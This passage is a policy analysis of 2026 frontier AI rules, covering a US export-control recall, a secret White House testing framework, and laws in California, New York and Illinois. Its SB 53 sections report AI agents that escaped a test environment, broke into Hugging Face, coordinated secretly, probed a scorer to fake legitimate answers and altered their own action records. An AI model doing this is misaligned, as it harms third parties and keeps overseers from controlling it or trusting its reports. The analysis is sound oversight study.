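The government used a law meant for other purposes to withdraw the two models. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so the models were shut down for everyone.

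The legal basis was new and possibly weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally was not one. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

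An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown, however, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

The restrictions ended with conditions. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for the tests.

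### How voluntary the agreements are

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI executives said the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. GPT-5.6 came out on July 9.

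The administration's position was that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", as an official said in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners who got early access to their models.

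Both accounts can be accurate. A developer can legally refuse a request, but it has to consider what the same government might do next. The order to remove Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect immediately, and the models were unavailable for more than two weeks. After that, a company would probably think hard before refusing a 30-day test.

Still, Anthropic had invited the American government to test Fable 5 before the recall, so the recall didn't punish a refusal to be tested. The threat of a recall is a weaker reason for companies to cooperate if cooperating doesn't reduce the risk. The incentive became clearer only when Lutnick made continued cooperation a condition of lifting the restrictions.

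Export law is also a poor substitute for a safety law. It is aimed at foreigners, so a developer that could verify its customers' nationality could have kept selling an unsafe model to Americans. And Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's security concern, so the company couldn't tell from it what to fix.

In its statement on the day of the recall, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That goes further than SB 1047, which left the release decision with the developer. The events of June strengthen the case for a testing law for companies as well as the public, because without one the government can still compel a company to act, but with less notice and fewer rules.

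### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4 officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement.

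People familiar with the agreement have described some of its contents. It reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer doesn't publish the weights), state of the art and a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources, however, said the last two terms had no clear definition. Developers are to submit versions close to those they plan to release. During the review, they must keep the model in a secure environment, log access in detail and limit their own employees' use of it.

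The last of these would be a real gain, if the reports are right, because a company can otherwise use a powerful model internally for months while outsiders know nothing about it. Testing a nearly finished version also makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned release.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most, though their developers would be unlikely to submit them anyway. Smaller American companies that publish their weights worry that customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

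Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for federal oversight of frontier models, wanted a civilian agency in charge instead of the national security agencies.

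The official reason for withholding the framework was weak. An official told Axios that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order already classifies the tests, and there is a good argument for keeping the questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well on them and attackers might learn from them. The rules on who does the testing, how long it lasts and what happens after a bad result are much less sensitive, and without them outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its agreement. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished.

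### Britain's access in autumn 2026

The British institute lost some of its access that same month. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test, which raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

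Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to Kelly, the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on September 22, two days before Politico's report. An American official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

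That is a reason for the United States to test first, but a weak reason to keep the institute out until after release. The institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June, and two teams can find more than one team would. The European Commission had run into a similar obstacle that spring. Anthropic told the Commission that the company needed American permission to share its first Mythos model, according to people cited by CNBC, and the two sides reached an agreement only after weeks of talks.

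In October the Trump administration reversed its request to the companies. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give the British institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Despite its funding and expertise, the institute still needs the developers' consent, whereas an auditor required by statute would have a legal right of access.

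## California's SB 53 and the AI incidents of summer 2026

SB 53, California's first AI safety law, gave outsiders no right to inspect a developer's tests. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he described it as a blueprint for other states. The law makes developers' own safety promises legally binding but relies mostly on developers to report whether they have kept them. Just over six months after it took effect, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked another company. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

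### How a promise becomes a duty

The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the duties in its analysis of the final bill:

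| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Yearly review; changes published with reasons within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Publish a report on each new model | All covered developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the time of release | The public, with redactions |
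| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a "critical safety incident" | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone could imminently die or be seriously hurt | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, the police or another suitable authority |

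A framework has to explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's controls. The law sets no thresholds and names no tests, but it requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework. Until 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked only bad publicity. Now it also risks a fine.

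A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and justifies the change, and the law doesn't let the state veto the revision. In February 2026, two months after the law took effect, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its promise to pause. A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate document, as OpenAI has done since May. SB 53 thus holds a company only to the promises in its current framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less.

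The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic had complained in 2024 that nothing stopped a company from misleading people about its safety plan, and this provision largely fixes that.

Someone still has to notice a false statement, most likely an employee. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A late amendment removed contractors, so a freelance red-teamer who finds that a company has misreported her results has no protection under this law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these limits.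 Before SB 53, releasing a model against company policy broke no law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. Now a large developer violates the law if it departs from its framework, and covered employees can report the violation.

### What the final law left out

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, yearly audits or ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours. It is stricter in one respect, because it allows a fine for ignoring a framework even if nobody gets hurt, while SB 1047's fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat.

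Wiener's own drafts of SB 53 went further than the law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, later amendments:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers
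- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
- made assessments of internal models confidential
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill at its last committee hearing, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to a CalMatters transcript. These accounts are compatible, since Newsom had already vetoed one bill and Wiener needed his signature.

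The smaller fine matters most for the largest companies. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in late 2026, takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about ten and a half minutes. The original $10 million maximum was also small, equal to about an hour and three-quarters of revenue. If releasing a model one day early raised that day's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $1.4 million, more than it would lose to the fine even if the state were certain to catch it.

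The fine applies to each violation, so a company that committed several could owe more. A finding that it had broken a safety law might also worry its customers and investors far more than the fine would. But someone has to discover the violation first, and the legislature had removed the audits that would have made discovery more likely.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The approach came from a working group that Newsom convened after his veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group's final report, based its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'".

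The group trusted developers because they know the most about their models, but wanted verification because companies may withhold what they know. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. If cigarette makers had been required to disclose their research, governments could have acted sooner without doing all the research themselves. For AI, the group recommended more disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

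SB 53 adopted most of this but left verification weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that later criticised the White House's secret testing rules, argued that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the group predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

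The working group also warned that governments would struggle to define an "adverse event" and to pay for enough staff to monitor incident reports (Inside Global Tech, 2025), and both problems came up within a year.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. It warned that without a law, companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Five months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave competition as a reason. Anthropic was right about the incentive, but the law it supported was too weak to remove it.

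OpenAI wanted California to fit its rules to national standards. In August 2025, it told Newsom that a patchwork of state laws "could slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025), an argument it had also made against SB 1047. It had less reason to object to SB 53, because the bill mainly required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, which OpenAI had already promised to do. However, OpenAI wrote to Newsom before the September amendments narrowed the bill.

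Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. They argued that the law should cover dangerous models regardless of who builds them, and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on company size. The trade groups were right that a small company could build a dangerous model. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty, and called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error. But the fine depends on how serious the violation is, so a paperwork error should bring a smaller one.

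### The first accusation

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog interpreted a sentence in OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards once a model posed a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that this interpretation was wrong, although it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI took the sentence to require the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

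OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it published the clarification in the safety report for the model whose release depended on it. Outsiders had no earlier text to check and couldn't repeat the expert judgement. If ambiguity protects companies in cases like this, SB 53 will reward vague writing, which the Seoul commitments had tried to prevent. A court could interpret unclear sentences against the company that wrote them, but only if the Attorney General brought a case.

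### The attack on Hugging Face

The summer's main incident began during a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

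OpenAI first thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some altered the records of their own actions.

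OpenAI's monitoring missed all this. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI got an internal alert on July 19, found evidence against its own agents on July 20 and publicly took responsibility on July 21. It acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

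### Why the law did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
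3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. OpenAI plainly did lose control of its agents, but the third kind requires a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The second kind requires harm from a risk that the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody has suggested that the attack came close to that threshold.

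The fourth kind is harder to rule out. It doesn't cover deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this to exclude OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to find out whether agents would falsify their own records, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Whether OpenAI had to report the episode would then have depended on whether fooling the scorer counts as getting around the developer's monitoring, and whether the episode showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

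Lawyers could reasonably disagree about both. The California State Assembly's summary for the same hearing described the reporting rule as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage, and left out deception. METR and Redwood published their findings about the altered records 16 days after Snow spoke, so he may not have had the facts that best supported a duty to report.

Even if OpenAI had reported losing control of its agents, the public might not have found out. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that does not name companies.

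A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every security breach that involves an AI company. That limit is sensible because an office that receives too many minor reports could miss the serious ones. But in this case hundreds of agents attacked another company, and their developer did not notice for a week. A threshold that excludes such an attack is too high for a law intended to give early warning, because under it the state learns of most dangers only after people have been hurt.

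### What outside investigators could examine

After the attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), apart from the removals the researchers noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

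OpenAI also limited what the researchers could study. Their work covered June 26 to July 13, although the first signs of trouble had appeared in May. METR (2026) explained that the work focused mostly on July 7 to 13 and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The researchers had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

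The public therefore knows a good deal about the agents' actions but much less about OpenAI's. "There's an open question of what OpenAI knew and when", Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local. He thought the researchers had done a good job but their report hardly touched on the company's organisational failures. METR called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent, and has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, as The Decoder reported. Both judgements are fair, because nobody outside OpenAI would have seen the transcripts without its consent, but a company that picks the questions can leave out those most likely to embarrass it.

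### How long the public waited

The attack on Hugging Face became public faster than some other failures of 2026. The table also includes Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon classifiers, which was a failure of safeguards rather than an attack by a model.

| Incident | When it happened | How the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 8 to 13 | Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16; OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 | 8 days from the start until the first notice, 13 until OpenAI's |
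| Earlier unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents | From May | OpenAI described it at a security conference on August 5 | At least two months |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Reuters reported it on September 4 | At least three months |
| Anthropic's classifiers do not run on contractors' traffic | May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it in August | At least three months after it ended |

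OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after finding the evidence, much sooner than SB 53's 15-day limit would have required. This counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, although Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was looking for the culprit. The German website case is more worrying because the public learned of it from journalists.

A deadline that starts at discovery also does little about poor monitoring. OpenAI took a week to learn of its agents' attack, and under SB 53 a company that took six months would still have 15 days to report it after that. Anthropic reviewed its old cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's announcement, and on July 30 it disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Meta soon reported a similar breakout. More cases had probably gone unnoticed or unreported. In May, METR had published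 a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that described 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped their test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A developer that looks for incidents and publishes them risks investigations and bad press, while one that doesn't look has nothing to report. Requiring developers to monitor for incidents would reduce this disadvantage, but SB 53's incident rule only requires them to report incidents.

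### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill offered "multiple state pathways" to act. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

The text of SB 1047 mostly supports Wiener on reporting. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so an incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt. The ways this could happen included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, and the attack fits both descriptions. The bill required developers to report each such incident, as its digest on LegiPlex confirms.

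OpenAI could have disputed that the attack increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, by arguing that it only revealed an existing risk. SB 53's rule on deception allows the same argument. SB 1047 would have made it easier to demand a report, because it did not also require proof that a model had deceived its developer.

SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have changed little in July, since OpenAI went public within about a day of finding out. It might have mattered more in May, if OpenAI knew about the German website then. The bill's audits could have made the biggest difference. An auditor with a legal right to unredacted material could have asked whether OpenAI followed its own safety plan, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. But the audits were to begin in 2026, so the first one might not have been finished by July, and an auditor could have missed the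 problem. SB 1047 would probably have produced a better account of the attack, but there is much less reason to think the bill would have prevented it.

Newsom's office rejected the criticism. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, pointed out that he had signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, and said that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From 2027, the law requires the state's technology department to recommend changes every year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the attack, but the Legislature can amend that definition at any time.

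Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful", though unfinished. By September he was calling the veto of SB 1047 a mistake. He could believe both, since a weak law may be better than none, but his defence of SB 53 didn't mention how much he had given up to get it. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna repeated that regulation belonged at the federal level.

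### The Attorney General and OpenAI's change of position

SB 53's framework requirements might apply as well as its incident rule. OpenAI's framework must explain how the company manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. If OpenAI didn't follow its framework, it broke the law even though it had no duty to report the attack.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September. On September 29 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta demanded more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.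 OpenAI can't limit this investigation to an 18-day period that it chooses. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. An investigation after a well-publicised attack may show whether OpenAI was, but it won't show whether companies that have stayed out of the news follow their frameworks.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to the law.

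The duty to monitor would fix a real weakness. But OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. It would exclude agents that falsified records or secretly coordinated inside OpenAI without touching anyone else's data. Earlier activity of that kind was the warning that could have led OpenAI to act before July. A better definition would also include a serious loss of control inside the company.

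One critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff and monitoring would burden smaller developers and create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. OpenAI itself warned Newsom in 2025 against placing large companies' compliance burdens on small ones. A young company that trains a model above the computing threshold does face this risk. The legislature could reduce the risk by applying the strictest monitoring duties only to large developers, but a small company whose agents can attack third parties should have to monitor them too.

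In September OpenAI supported four more California bills. Two of them would create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The company had opposed SB 1047, so this is a considerable change, and it weakens the suspicion that OpenAI will resist any outside check. But the change came after its agents had attacked another company, which made opposing regulation much harder to defend. Support for particular audit rules, with real access for auditors and penalties, would be better evidence that OpenAI accepts outside checks than support for audits in general.

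### Proposals from Carnegie

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast for detailed rules. They argue that acting too early could lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed. They call the law a "critical first step" and want California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess developers' claims. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

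Some of this depends on how officials apply the existing law. The report discusses how detailed a framework should be, which matters for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, and how the state should sort the incident reports it receives. But better sorting cannot help with incidents that companies don't have to report, so the state would also need to change the definition of a reportable incident.

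California will have a hard time finding independent experts, judging by where people who worked on the Carnegie report are now employed. Michael Chen, who helped write it, works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar, who also helped write it and had co-led the governor's working group, has moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI.

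## New York and Illinois: from disclosure to compulsory audits

New York and Illinois have both passed frontier AI laws modelled on California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act relies on disclosure, as California's law does, but gives a state office more control over it. Illinois's SB 315 also makes the largest developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so for now they can be judged only on their text.

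### What New York requires

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations for a model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large developer. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated in New York.

The required documents are also much the same as in California. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using models internally.

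Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so delaying a formal conclusion should not extend the deadline. Developers must report imminent danger within 24 hours, as in California. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

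New York also went further than California by creating a regulator. Large developers pay for the new office, which is in the Department of Financial Services and will register them and review incident reports. It can write regulations, including ones that require more reporting or publication, whereas California's officials can only recommend changes. The office is still small and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James set up a separate unit to lead enforcement of the law (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

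### What Hochul changed

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The changes brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul often makes this kind of deal instead of vetoing a bill.

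| Subject | Legislature's version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the most duties | Those above a computing threshold | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What developers must report | Events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request | The four kinds of incident in California's law |
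| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The bill as first introduced required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before Hochul got involved, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The narrower definition of an incident may turn out to be the most harmful change. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the legislature's wider version, which, like SB 1047's, would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The final law uses California's definition, which state officials there said did not cover it. Illinois copied that definition too. Both governors had signed their laws before the attack revealed the problem with the definition. New York's new office might close part of the gap by regulation, though a company could argue that the office has no power to widen a definition the legislature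 wrote.

### The Illinois audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 in May 2026, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California would have enacted such a requirement two years earlier if Governor Newsom had not vetoed SB 1047.

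The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same size thresholds and reporting deadlines as New York. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying.

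The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The report must describe and explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. The audit need not check whether the developer reported every incident, because that duty is in a different section.

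Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the full report, the developer may still redact it. They might get the full version in a lawsuit or an investigation, and the law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests.

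A bad audit result has no automatic consequence. The law sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to take a model off the market. The Attorney General can sue a developer for ignoring its framework, making a false statement or failing to have an audit done. The maximum fines are the same as in New York.

### An imagined year under the law

Suppose that a Chicago company called Lakeshore earned $900 million in 2027 and trains models above the computing threshold.

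In January 2028 Lakeshore publishes its framework, promising that biologists will spend at least 200 hours trying to get weapons advice out of each new model and that a safety committee will approve every release. Lakeshore also renews its yearly disclosure statement and pays its share of the state's cost of administering the law.

In March a rival launches a new model. Lakeshore rushes to release its own and cuts the biologists' time to 120 hours. Its model report summarises the results accurately but leaves out the hours, so readers cannot tell that the biologists had less time.

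In May, one of Lakeshore's agents escapes a test environment and copies another company's files. The agent hurts nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage. Lakeshore does not have to report the incident unless the agent also deceives it in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

In June, Lakeshore hires an auditor for a fixed fee. The auditor's team reads the test records in Lakeshore's offices and finds that 80 hours of testing are missing. In its report, delivered on September 1, the auditor concludes that Lakeshore substantially complied except for the shortened test. The auditor includes the company's explanation and recommends that the safety committee check the hours before approving a release.

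Lakeshore has until October 1 to publish the summary and the redacted report. The Attorney General can then sue for up to $1 million or accept a promise to improve. By then, the model will have been on sale for about seven months.

In November Lakeshore rewrites its framework and publishes its reasons for the change, as the law requires. The framework now promises "extensive" testing by biologists, without giving a number that next year's auditor could check.

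Still, under California's or New York's law, the public would probably have learned of the missing hours only if an employee spoke up or the state happened to investigate, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year. But the auditor could find the problem only because Lakeshore had made a precise promise, and Illinois law allows vaguer ones.

### Objections to compulsory audits

There may not be enough people to do the audits. Before Pritzker signed the bill, the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions warned that the auditing industry needed to carry it out "doesn't yet exist at scale". METR and Redwood needed three researchers and six days on site to study how OpenAI's agents behaved, mostly during a single week, and an audit of a whole company would take far more.

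The audit duty starts almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the law, which gives auditing firms time to prepare, and few companies are large enough to need them. Firms can also bring in outside specialists instead of employing them. California may help create the market, since StateScoop reports that Newsom ordered officials in September to speed up a system for independently auditing AI models. A harder problem is that many of the specialists have worked for the developers or hope to. Illinois bans financial ties between the auditing firm and the developer, but it only requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest among individual members of the audit team.

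Auditors also lack agreed standards. The law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely for AI safety. Illinois partly avoids this problem by having auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework. If a company promised 200 hours of red-teaming and did 120, an auditor can identify the shortfall without deciding how much red-teaming is enough. However, a company with low standards can get a clean report, and customers may take it as proof that the model is safe.

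A developer chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one next year. An auditor that wants to keep its client therefore has a reason to describe a serious failure as a small one. The ban on payments that depend on the result prevents the most blatant version of this, and the lead auditor has to sign the report. But the law doesn't clearly stop an auditing firm from selling the same developer other services, and a firm hoping for a consulting contract might be lenient in the audit. Illinois already collects fees from large developers to administer the law. It could use those fees to pay auditors chosen by the state, which would remove most of the conflict.

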